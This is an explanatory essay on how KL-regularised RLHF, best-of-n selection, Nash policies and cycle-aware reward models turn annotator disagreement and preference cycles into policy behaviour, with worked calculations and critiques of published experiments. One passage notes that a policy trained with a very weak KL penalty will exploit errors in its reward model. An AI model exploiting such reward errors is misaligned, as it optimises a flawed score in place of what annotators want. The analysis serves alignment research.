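*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) expresses the same result in terms of annotators. If a share p of them prefers response y to one alternative, and the reward model has learned that share exactly, the probability of y is proportional to ref(y) × p^(1/β). The paper gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

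### The worked cases

The table gives the probability of the highest-scoring response, calculated by applying the formula to the scores from earlier examples with equal reference probabilities for all responses.

| Source of the margin | Highest-scoring response | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair with a 3–2 split | A | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9% |
| Cycle with one duplicated label | A | 48% | 98.5% | over 99.9% |
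| Pooled 60–40 groups | B | 51% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Chance margin of 0.05 between two responses | either | 51% | 62% | 99.3% |
| Balanced cycle, exact tie | none | 33% each | 33% each | 33% each |

For the 3–2 split, the odds at β = 0.1 are 1.5 to the 10th power, or about 58 to 1. In the cycle with a duplicated label, A leads C by 0.42, so the policy writes A 66 times as often as C, although the only label on that pair ranks C above A. If a software fault produced the duplicate, that fault is why the policy favors A over C. In the pooled groups, B leads A by 0.305, so the policy writes B 21 times as often as A, although 60% of annotators prefer A.

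Dividing β by 10 raises the odds to the 10th power. At β = 0.1, odds of 100 to 1 require a margin of 0.46, which corresponds to annotators splitting about 61–39. At β = 0.01, they require a margin of only 0.046, or a 51–49 split. A margin of 0.05 that arose by chance gives odds of about 1.6 to 1 at β = 0.1 and 148 to 1 at β = 0.01.

An exact tie leaves the policy equal to the reference model at any β, because it scales every response's probability by the same factor. If the reference model writes A 70% of the time, the trained policy does too. The reference model also matters when there is a margin. If it writes B 1,000 times for every A, and annotators prefer A by 3 to 2, the policy at β = 0.1 still writes A only about 5% of the time.

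### Best-of-n selection

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n selection, they draw n responses from the reference model and keep the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so margins of 0.84 and 0.0001 have the same effect.

When two responses are equally likely, best-of-n sampling returns the higher-scoring one unless all n draws produce the other, so its probability is 1 − (1/2)^n. That is 94% for n = 4 and 98.4% for n = 6, close to the 98.3% that KL-regularised training at β = 0.1 gives for a 3–2 split. With three equally likely responses and n = 4, it returns the top one 80% of the time and the bottom one 1%. For a chance margin of 0.05, even best-of-four therefore favours the higher-scoring of two responses much more strongly than KL-regularised training at β = 0.1, which gives it a probability of 62%.

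Best-of-n raises the probability of rare responses less than KL-regularised training does, because it can choose only from the n responses it samples from the reference model. If the reference model writes a response once in 1,000 draws, best-of-16 will select it at most 1.6% of the time. If the same response had a reward margin of 0.84 over everything else, KL-regularised training at β = 0.1 would raise its probability to 82%.

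### Chance decides a cycle

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* argues that chance in training will usually break the tie between the scores in a balanced cycle, and that the policy will then favour one response even though it is no better than the others.

The researchers tested this on Gemma 2 2B without instruction tuning, using a prompt that asked for a favourite colour out of red, green and blue. They invented three voters whose rankings form a cycle and generated 2,048 comparisons, picking two colours and one voter at random for each. They fitted a reward model to these labels and trained a policy against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy ended up answering green with probability one.

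Sampling alone could produce the margin. With 2,048 comparisons, chance differences in the votes typically separate the best-fitting scores of two colours by about 0.06. This gives the higher-scoring colour odds of 1.8 to 1 at β = 0.1 and about 400 to 1 at β = 0.01. The researchers set the starting KL coefficient to zero, so nothing in the objective restrained the policy, and any margin would eventually lead to a single answer. The experiment confirms that limiting case but doesn't test the values of β that developers normally use. The researchers describe the choice of green as arbitrary, but they show only one simulation, which can't establish that each colour would win about a third of the time.

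Another test used the five-voter colour example, in which three voters like blue best. When red, green and blue were all available, the policy, a trained language model, answered red almost every time. When green was removed, it answered blue. Both answers follow the Borda order of the pooled groups, which changed because green was removed, even though the policy had hardly ever chosen green.

The researchers anticipate the objection that a KL penalty or early stopping would soften these results. They reply that both only keep the policy closer to the pretrained model, which nobody has aligned with the voters' preferences. That is a fair description of an exact tie, where the pretrained model's probabilities alone determine how the policy chooses between the tied responses.

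### Over-representing the majority

Cycles and pooled groups produce wrong scores, but a policy can misrepresent annotators even when the scores are exactly right. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) named the extreme form of this "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. In their example, 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. Without a penalty, the best policy always writes the first response. With a penalty, the margin of only 0.04 means that, by the formula, the policy would write the first response 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

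A larger β doesn't solve the problem, because it also gives the reference model more influence. At β = 1, if people split evenly between two responses and the reference model writes one of them 99% of the time, the policy also writes that one 99% of the time. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with other measures from the same family does not remove the bias.

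Whether a policy should reproduce the split depends on why annotators disagreed. On a question of opinion, if 60% of annotators prefer one answer and the policy gives it 98% of the time, the other 40% are barely represented. Slocum and colleagues add that the optimal policy may use one of two synonyms nearly all the time even when people don't mind which it uses. But they concede that if the disagreement is random error, overweighting the majority acts like a majority vote and removes noise. When 20% of labels flip at random, a 75% preference appears as 65% in the labels, and at β = 0.1 the policy still favours the better response by 488 to 1.

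### Changing the regularisation

The KL penalty rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses (entropy) and penalises it for producing responses to which the reference model assigns low probability (cross-entropy). Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each term its own coefficient, α for entropy and β for cross-entropy. The optimal probability of a response y is then proportional to ref(y)^(β/α) × e^(r(y)/α).

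The effect of a margin now depends only on α. If the reference probabilities are equal, a 3–2 split leads the policy to give the majority response a probability of 98.3% at α = 0.1, 88% at α = 0.2 and 60% at α = 1, where the policy matches the annotators. Xiao and colleagues derive a remedy called preference matching, which corresponds to α = 1 with no reference model. They apply it only to responses that resemble natural language.

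One experiment trained two models with PPO to test whether each policy would match the preferences implied by its reward model. With standard training, the divergence between the policy and those preferences was 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for the smaller OPT-1.3B, so both policies were far from matching. Preference matching lowered the divergence to 1.57 and 0.68, a reduction of less than half for each model.

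A policy that matches the reward model is only as good as the model's scores. For the pooled groups, α = 1 and equal reference probabilities give B 51%, A 38% and C 11%, but 60% of annotators put A first, 40% put B first and nobody puts C first. Slocum and colleagues' proof for more than two responses assumes that Bradley–Terry scores can fit the preferences, and they mention cyclic preferences as a case where this assumption fails.

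The Soft Preference Learning experiments tested the wider claim that KL-regularised training makes a model's answers too uniform. The baseline was DPO, which has the same optimal policy as reward modelling followed by KL-regularised optimisation. The experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, fine-tuned on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1, with 16 responses drawn for each of 500 prompts. The usual way to get more varied text is to raise the sampling temperature, which evens out the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Soft Preference Learning did better than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations of a quality measure and a diversity measure, and better than every other sampling method tested on six. DPO at a temperature of 1.4 often produced strings of non-words.

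A further test counted how many maths problems a model solved at least once in 128 attempts. It checked the answers for correctness and used no reward scores, unlike best-of-n selection by a reward model. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

| Problems | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
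| GSM8K, hard | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| MATH, hard | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |
| MATH, medium | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |

More variety helped on hard problems, where the model's most likely approach often fails, and hurt on medium ones. The best setting differed between the two datasets. The researchers drew only 200 problems from each and divided them by difficulty, so a gap of a few points may come from only a handful of problems. When they added min-p sampling, which drops very unlikely words, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard MATH problems.

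These results support the direction of the prediction, since a larger entropy term made the answers more varied. They don't test the size of the effect, because the researchers didn't compare how often a model gave an answer with the share of annotators who preferred it. The power of 1/β therefore remains theoretical.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash policies

Changing the regularisation leaves the scores unchanged. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes dropping them and using a maximal lottery instead. This is a probability distribution over responses such that, if one response is drawn from it and one from any other distribution, annotators prefer the lottery's response at least as often as the other. Munos and colleagues use game theory to train a policy to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent. The result, called a Nash policy, is nearly the same as a maximal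 lottery, and the two coincide if indifferent annotators choose at random.

In a balanced cycle, the lottery gives each response a probability of one third. The probabilities are the same for the cycle with a duplicated label, because a second copy of A over B doesn't change the proportion of labels on that pair that favour A. If the margins differ, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For example, if 90% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, the margins are 80, 20 and 20 points, so C gets two thirds and A and B get a sixth each.

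In the colour experiment, the researchers trained a second policy with an algorithm that approximates a maximal lottery. It chose each colour about 33% of the time when the voters' preferences formed a cycle, and almost always chose blue when three of the five voters put blue first. The researchers gave this policy help that the PPO policy didn't get: they made a tenth of each training batch an even mix of the three colours, raised the entropy coefficient, and trained for 30 epochs instead of 4. The policy also read the voters' preferences from a table of vote shares, so it didn't need a learned preference model. The blue result suggests that the extra entropy didn't produce the even split, but the experiment only tested a choice between three words, which is very different from generating open-ended text.

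Liu and colleagues work out when a Nash policy avoids collapse. If no pair is tied, it concentrates on a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and otherwise it writes at least three different responses. A reward-trained policy, by contrast, collapses onto one response in either case as β approaches zero, and that response may not be the Condorcet winner. (This requires a single highest score, since an exact tie leaves the policy at the reference for every positive β.)

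They present Nash policies as a way to preserve minority preferences, because under their assumptions a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the probability that one exists. Like their result on cycles, this holds for a small panel, so the variety in the Nash policy's answers may come from which annotators happened to be on the panel.

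When there is a Condorcet winner, a Nash policy gives the minority's preferred response less probability than KL-regularised training does. For a 3–2 split, it writes A every time, compared with 98.3% of the time for KL-regularised training at β = 0.1. In one example by Liu and colleagues, a response that beats its three rivals with 51%, 52% and 53% of the vote gets all the probability. For the pooled groups, the Nash policy corrects the reward model's choice of winner by always writing A, which the majority wants but 40% of annotators rank last. Near a tie, a small error that moves one pair from 49% to 51% can switch the policy completely from one response to the other. In practice, Nash training also includes KL penalties, which would weaken all of these effects.

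### Repeated rounds of labelling and training

Developers often collect new labels on the trained policy's responses, refit the reward model and train again. Dong and colleagues analyse a version in which each round starts from the previous round's policy and multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The policy can stop changing only when this factor is the same for every response it still writes, which means the reward model gives all those responses the same score.

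For a single pair with a 3–2 split, each round at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of A by 58. Starting from even odds, they are 58 to 1 after one round, about 3,300 to 1 after two and 190,000 to 1 after three. The policy approaches producing only A, which leaves no other responses for the reward model to rank.

If the policy writes the three responses in a balanced cycle equally often, their scores tie and the policy doesn't change. If it starts with A at 50% and B and C at 25% each, C scores highest, as in the earlier example. After one round at β = 0.1, the policy writes C 71% of the time, A 27% and B 2%, and the next reward model ranks B highest. Each round moves the policy toward the response that beats the one it currently writes most often.

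Dong and colleagues also prove that this process is not guaranteed to reduce either the frequency of cycles or the information the embedding loses. Their result is purely theoretical and depends on resetting the reference model each round. If developers instead penalise distance from the original model in every round, the 3–2 pair settles at 58 to 1 and the reward model still ranks A above B.

### How real training differs from the formula

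Developers usually stop training before the policy reaches its optimum. In a simple model of training with equal reference probabilities, the log odds of A over B rise at a rate equal to the reward margin d minus β times the current log odds. After time t, the log odds are (d/β)(1 − e^(−βt)). For a 3–2 split at t = 5, the policy writes A 83% of the time if β = 0.1 and 88% if β = 0.01, compared with 98.3% and practically 100% at the optimum. After such a short run, the length of training matters more than β. Xiao and colleagues point out that early stopping reduces the bias but can't remove it, since training still moves the policy towards the same optimum.

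A real policy also writes text word by word, so A and B usually stand for kinds of response, each covering many texts with different scores. A kind's total probability depends on the average of e^(r/β) over its texts, and the highest-scoring texts contribute most to that average. If the scores within a kind are normally distributed with standard deviation s, this has the same effect as adding s²/(2β) to the kind's average score. At β = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.3 adds 0.45, which would outweigh the margin from a 3–2 split. So the policy may favour a less popular kind of response because its scores vary more.

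A policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so it tends to respond similarly to similar prompts. If chance margins favour different kinds of response on different prompts, many of them will probably cancel out in training. A consistent bias, such as a small bonus for length, would instead accumulate over thousands of prompts. This is an inference from how neural networks generalise, and the colour experiment can't test it because it used a single prompt.

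Outside such experiments, language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion, according to Santurkar and colleagues, whom Xiao and colleagues cite. A low β in the formula could explain this, but so could the training data or an overconfident reward model.

Developers often normalise rewards before training the policy. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 2, the 3–2 margin falls to 0.20 and the odds at β = 0.1 drop from 58:1 to about 8:1. If it is 0.5, the margin doubles and the odds rise to about 3,300:1. Two projects with identical labels and the same β can therefore produce very different policies.

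## Language models trained on cleaned data or with reward models that represent cycles

Developers can respond to preference cycles by deleting preferences until the rest are consistent, or by keeping every label and training a reward model that represents cycles. Researchers have tried both, usually using other language models to judge the results.

### Deleting preferences until no cycle remains

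Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, worked with preferences that came from judge models, not people. Several judges compared every pair of responses to a prompt, in both orders, so that a habit of favouring the first answer would cancel out. The researchers then ranked the responses in three steps:

1. Each judgement adds one to the weight of an arrow from the preferred response to the other. If judgements on a pair conflict, the pair has arrows in both directions.
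2. They put the responses in a line and delete every arrow that points backwards, choosing the order that deletes the least total weight.
3. They rank each response by how many others the remaining arrows lead to.

The chosen order contradicts as few judgements as possible, which is not what Bradley–Terry training aims to do. In the cycle with one duplicated label, this order would contradict one of the four labels, while the ranking by fitted scores contradicts two. Finding the best order takes too long when there are many responses, so Hu and colleagues use a fast approximation.

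The procedure returns a ranking even when the responses are tied. In a balanced two-thirds cycle, three orders require deleting the same minimum weight, so the choice between them is arbitrary. If the procedure picks A, B, C, all the remaining labels agree with that order. A Bradley–Terry model trained on them would push A's score above B's and B's above C's without limit instead of scoring the three equally, even though two thirds of annotators prefer C to A. The same thing happens with any cleaned dataset if the model can give each response any score, because the remaining labels contain no cycles. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by using the ranking directly instead of training a reward model on it.

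### What the deletion improved

In the first test, Qwen2-72B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote ten answers to each question and the judges picked one. The questions came from five benchmarks covering programming, two levels of mathematics, multi-step assistant tasks and open-ended instructions. The table gives the average score of the chosen answers. Answers picked at random averaged 51.29.

| Judges | All preferences kept | Cycles removed | Gain |
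|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 52.04 | 53.33 | 1.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.73 | 53.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.25 | 53.54 | 1.29 |
| Qwen2-72B | 53.07 | 55.02 | 1.95 |
| The three small judges together | 54.87 | 56.05 | 1.18 |

Removing cycles raised scores with every judge, but only by one or two points. The largest gain, with Qwen2-72B as the judge, came mostly from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The score there rose by 7.9 points, or about 13 problems, while the other four benchmarks rose by less than half a point on average. Replacing the three small judges with three larger ones made a much bigger difference than cleaning, raising the average from 56.05 to 60.89.

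The "all preferences kept" column may also be a weak baseline. In a cycle, the arrows lead from every response to every other, so ranking by reach gives a tie, which the researchers break by listing order. If they used this rule on the uncleaned preferences too, some of the gain comes from replacing an arbitrary choice with an informed one. Counting each answer's votes is a better comparison. Since the judges compared every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the same votes would rank the answers in the same order as the count. With the three small judges, vote counting averaged 53.73, 2.3 points below the cleaned ranking, and scored lower on all five benchmarks. This is the best evidence in the paper that removing cycles can beat a single score per response.

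The researchers also asked the same judges to rate each answer from 1 to 5, which makes cycles impossible. A majority vote over those ratings averaged only 52.70, so consistent judgements are not necessarily more informative.

The second test ranked 30 language models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 open-ended instructions. Four larger judges compared the models' answers, and the researchers measured how well the final ranking correlated with AlpacaEval's own. On a scale where 100 means the same order, removing cycles raised the correlation from 70.7 to 72.5 for the four judges together and by 0.8 to 5.3 points for single judges. AlpacaEval's ranking comes from a GPT-4 judge, so the test measures agreement with another language model.

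Only the third test involved training a model. Qwen1.5-14B wrote eight answers to each of 5,000 prompts, each method being compared chose the best one for each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned two small models on the chosen answers. An existing reward model then scored the trained models' responses on the four parts of HH-RLHF.

| Answers used for training | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
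| None (original model) | 65.07 | 62.37 |
| Random answer | 66.14 | 61.30 |
| Longest answer | 66.65 | 62.52 |
| Chosen by ContraSolver, an earlier method for resolving contradictions | 66.66 | 62.35 |
| Chosen by three judges after removing cycles | 67.17 | 63.00 |

The last two Mistral figures are averages of the four scores in the paper, which prints 62.85 and 63.50 instead. On these averages, removing cycles scores about half a point higher than picking the longest answer for both models. No row shows the three judges choosing answers without cycle removal, so the improvement could come from using three judges. The scores also come from a scalar reward model, which may have its own bias towards length.

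### Whether most cycles are noise

Hu and colleagues conclude from these gains that most observed cycles are artefacts of noise. When GPT-4o compared ten answers to the same question, its preferences contained at least one cycle for 64% of the HumanEval problems and 38% of the questions from MATH. Its preferences were much more consistent than these rates suggest, because ten answers contain 120 triples and a problem counts as cyclic if even one triple is. If cycles occurred independently across triples, a rate of 64% would mean that fewer than 1% of triples were cyclic, compared with 25% for a judge choosing at random. Cycles tend to cluster, so the real share is probably higher than this estimate.

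The noise explanation is plausible for these benchmarks. Four of the five have answers that can be right or wrong, so a cycle among programs or proofs must involve a mistake or a tie. If several programs all pass the tests, a judge that must name a winner may choose almost at random. This reasoning doesn't extend to MultiPref's disputes over length and format, where annotators wanted different things. Asking the same judge again would help, because a cycle caused by noise should usually disappear, while a real one should return.

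Their theorem assumes that a true order exists, so it doesn't settle the question. It also assumes that each judge independently reverses each true preference with a fixed probability below one half. Under these assumptions, the procedure recovers the true order with high probability if there are enough judges. For ten responses in a strict order and a 30% error rate, the formula guarantees a 95% chance of recovery only with about 375 judges or more, while the experiments used three or four. The bound probably greatly overstates the number needed, but the independence assumption is a more serious problem. Language models may share errors, such as overrating long answers, and adding more judges would then not help.

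Cleaning also needs more comparisons per prompt than developers usually have. With ten responses, three judges and both orders, each prompt takes 270 comparisons, whereas typical reward data have one. The researchers reduced the number needed by choosing comparisons adaptively. With half of the comparisons, the average score was 54.91, about three quarters of the way from the score for random choice to the score for the full procedure.

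### Benchmark scores of models that represent cycles

General preference models keep contradictory labels and represent cycles with vectors. Zhang and colleagues trained these models and ordinary Bradley–Terry models on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench.

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Vectors of length 2 | Length 4 | Length 6 | Length 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 74.85 | 80.33 | 80.43 | 82.29 | 81.00 |
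| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.56 | 91.37 | 91.60 | 91.86 | 91.90 |

The headline gains of 7.44 and 1.34 points over the Bradley–Terry model are for the best of four vector lengths, chosen by score on the benchmark itself. All four lengths did better than the Bradley–Terry model, though, so the choice of length doesn't explain the improvement. With Gemma, the best model gained 12.3 points in each of the two chat categories and 5.6 in reasoning, and lost 0.4 in safety.

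These gains are not evidence that the models learned cycles. Each RewardBench item is a separate pair, so a scalar model can get every item right without representing a cycle. The vectors can also fit preferences that have a consistent order but that no scores can match, like those in Xing's example. And a larger and differently scaled output layer may be easier to train, particularly on a small base model.

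Zhang and colleagues also tested versions without requiring vectors to have length one, and without the component that weights the planes by prompt. All 16 Gemma versions scored between 80.18 and 82.29, so neither feature explains Gemma's gain. The 16 Llama versions scored between 90.18 and 91.90, and three did worse than the Bradley–Terry model. For Llama, the larger base model, the details of the design mattered as much as the switch from scores to vectors.

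Huang and colleagues used the same two base models and similar training data but tested on RewardBench 2, where the model has to pick a good response from four.

| Reward model | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General preference, length 2 | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| General preference, length 4 | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic, length 2 plus a reward | 57.63 | 70.95 |
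| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic, length 4 plus a reward | 57.12 | 70.67 |

Here, the lead of general preference models with Gemma shrank from more than five points to half a point at most, and with Llama they were slightly behind. The hybrid model beat the best alternative by 1.23 and 0.85 points. Huang and colleagues give particular weight to its results on the Ties category, where each question has several equally valid answers. The percentages in that category all correspond to whole numbers out of 102, so the hybrid's lead over the Bradley–Terry model is two questions with Gemma and one with Llama. In their tests, removing one design feature changed the hybrid's average by between −1.14 and +0.58 points, about as much as its overall lead.

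### Policies trained on general preference scores

To test whether better benchmark accuracy leads to better policies, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-it, a chat model from Meta, for three rounds with each kind of reward model. In each round, the policy writes several responses per prompt and the preference model compares them. Training then raises the probability of a response according to its average result. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) averages the probabilities of winning, while the paper's own algorithm, general preference optimisation (GPO), averages the log odds.

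Averaging turns the comparisons back into one number per response, but that number depends on which responses the policy currently produces. It therefore behaves much like a Bradley–Terry score refitted after every round, except that developers don't need new labels each time the policy changes. The paper proves that the average of the policies over many rounds approaches a Nash policy. The experiments, however, ran for three rounds and tested each round's policy rather than the average. When preferences form a cycle, a single round's policy may still be shifting toward whichever response beats the one it currently produces most.

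AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to one from GPT-4-turbo. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' tendency to favour longer answers. The table gives the results after the third round with GPT-4-turbo as the judge. The untrained model had a win rate of 23.3% and a length-controlled win rate of 23.1%.

| Reward model size and algorithm | Win rate, Bradley–Terry | Win rate, general preference | Length-controlled, Bradley–Terry | Length-controlled, general preference | Extra length with general preference |
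|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% | 17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% | 20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% | 22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% | 65% |

Which reward model produced the better policy depends on whether win rates are controlled for response length. Across the three rounds, general preference models gave the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons but the lower length-controlled rate in 10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vectors may capture the value of thorough answers that cover several aspects of a question. That is possible, but a reward model that had merely learned to favour length would produce the same pattern. When they normalised the training objective by response length, the length-controlled rates after one round were nearly equal, at 45.55% and 45.51%.

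On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades multi-turn conversations out of 10, the general preference models scored higher in 4 of 12 comparisons, all with the 2B reward model. The 8B model with GPO produced the longest answers, and its score fell to 7.54 in the third round, below the untrained policy's 8.03 and the Bradley–Terry policy's 8.26.

The policy with a 48.3% win rate under GPT-4-turbo had a 74.8% win rate on the same benchmark when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Changing the judge moved the result by 26.5 points, compared with about four points for changing the reward model. AlpacaEval also measures every policy against the same opponent, so it can't detect whether three policies beat each other in a cycle.

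### Policies trained on the hybrid model

Huang and colleagues combined their hybrid model with a variant of SPPO that changes the preference scores each round. In round t, the variant multiplies the ordinary reward margin by 1 + λ/√t and the vector part by 1 − λ/√t, with λ = 1 in the main experiments. This is meant to teach the language model the general ranking first and the cyclic details later.

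With reward models built on Gemma-2B-it, the full method reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 1.75 points above the hybrid model with fixed weights. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it won 46.8% of comparisons in the last round, compared with 40.9% for a Bradley–Terry model with SPPO and 42.1% for a general preference model with SPPO. On MT-Bench it scored 8.29, compared with 7.70 for the general preference model's policy.

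Because of the weights, these gains are weak evidence that representing cycles helps. With λ = 1, the vector part has a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the ordinary reward has weights of 2, 1.71 and 1.58, so the first round uses only a scalar reward. The best policies came from a method that gave the vector part less weight than the plain hybrid did, so the gain over fixed weights can't come from using more of the cyclic information. A fair check would train the Bradley–Terry model with the same schedule of larger margins.

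The results were also less clear with reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the second round, the fixed weights scored higher on MT-Bench (8.42 against 8.14), which Huang and colleagues attribute to sensitivity to λ. When they used the Gemma-based reward models to train a larger policy, Gemma-2-9B-it, the full method reached a length-controlled win rate of 52.20%, compared with 48.79% for Bradley–Terry with SPPO and 38.38% before training. The full method differs from Bradley–Terry with SPPO in both the reward model and the algorithm.

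### Training a policy to answer its own answers

Pásztor and colleagues train a language model without a reward for single responses. The model plays two roles based on a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. As the Leader, it answers the prompt. As the Follower, it sees that answer with an instruction to improve it. Training rewards the Follower when a preference model prefers its answer to the Leader's, and rewards the Leader when the preference is reversed. In a cycle, the Follower's best reply is always the response that beats the Leader's, so the Leader should pick the response that loses by the smallest majority.

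Stepping through the cycle could help a user who keeps asking until an answer suits them. Suppose the three types of annotator in the Condorcet paradox are equally common and the user belongs to one of them. A policy that had collapsed onto one response would repeat it on every attempt. A Nash policy draws each answer independently, so it produces the user's favourite within two attempts 56% of the time and within three 70% of the time. The Follower steps through the cycle, so it produces the favourite within two attempts 67% of the time and always within three.

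The first experiment started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small chat model, and a preference model trained on HelpSteer2. The scalar baseline was RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Policy | Preferred to the starting model | Preferred to RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59.3% | |
| Nash | 72.1% | 60.7% |
| Stackelberg, Leader's answer | 73.4% | 61.3% |
| Stackelberg, Follower's answer | 80.0% | 65.6% |

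Both game-based methods did better than the scalar baseline, but the judge was the paper's own preference model, which those methods optimise directly. All the policies used a KL coefficient of 0.001, the smallest value tried and a tenth of the usual minimum. With so weak a penalty, a policy will exploit any errors in its reward model. The Leader and the Nash policy were practically tied head to head, at 50.3%.

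The Follower's advantage comes partly from having a second attempt, but that alone isn't enough. RLOO's revisions of its own answers beat the originals only 40.3% of the time, while the Follower's revisions beat the Leader's answers 60.6% of the time. A Follower trained on a scalar reward could also learn to revise a draft into a higher-scoring answer, without any cyclic preferences. The experiment therefore shows the value of training for revision more clearly than the value of pairwise preferences.

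A larger experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The comparison model was trained with DPO from the same starting point and on the same prompts. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
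| Starting model | 8.83% | 14.26% | 67.46% |
| DPO | 33.37% | 40.15% | 75.23% |
| Stackelberg, Leader | 35.04% | 25.59% | 71.71% |
| Stackelberg, Follower | 44.57% | 34.47% | 61.92% |

The Leader is slightly ahead of DPO on the length-controlled measure but nearly 15 points behind on the raw one, so here too the conclusion depends on the adjustment for length. The Follower had the best length-controlled rate of the four but followed checkable instructions less often than the model it started from. The starting model itself dropped to 59.89% on IFEval when Pásztor and colleagues used it as a Follower, and they suggest the longer prompt as a cause. The DPO model also learned from answers and feedback by frontier models, whereas the Stackelberg model's feedback came from a single 70-billion-parameter judge. The DPO and Stackelberg models differ in too many ways for the gap to show how much a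 scalar reward hurts performance.

### The experiment that would isolate contradictory labels

None of the four papers varies only the share of cyclic or contradictory labels, trains a Bradley–Terry model on each version of the data, and then measures the resulting policies. Hu and colleagues removed cycles but trained no reward model. Zhang and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues, trained reward models on cyclic datasets but reported policy results only for ordinary preference data. The colour experiment in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* trained a reward model and a policy on a cycle, but the policy had only three words to choose from.

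UltraFeedback could supply the data for such an experiment. Labels based on one criterion contain no cycles. Researchers could create cycles in a chosen 10% or 30% of prompts by labeling different pairs of responses with different criteria, without changing the prompts, the responses or the number of labels. They would need to train several policies on each version, with different random seeds and at more than one value of β. It would be useful to measure how often policies trained on identical labels give opposite answers to the same prompt. Benchmark scores might barely change even if they did, because the responses in a balanced cycle are about equally good on average.
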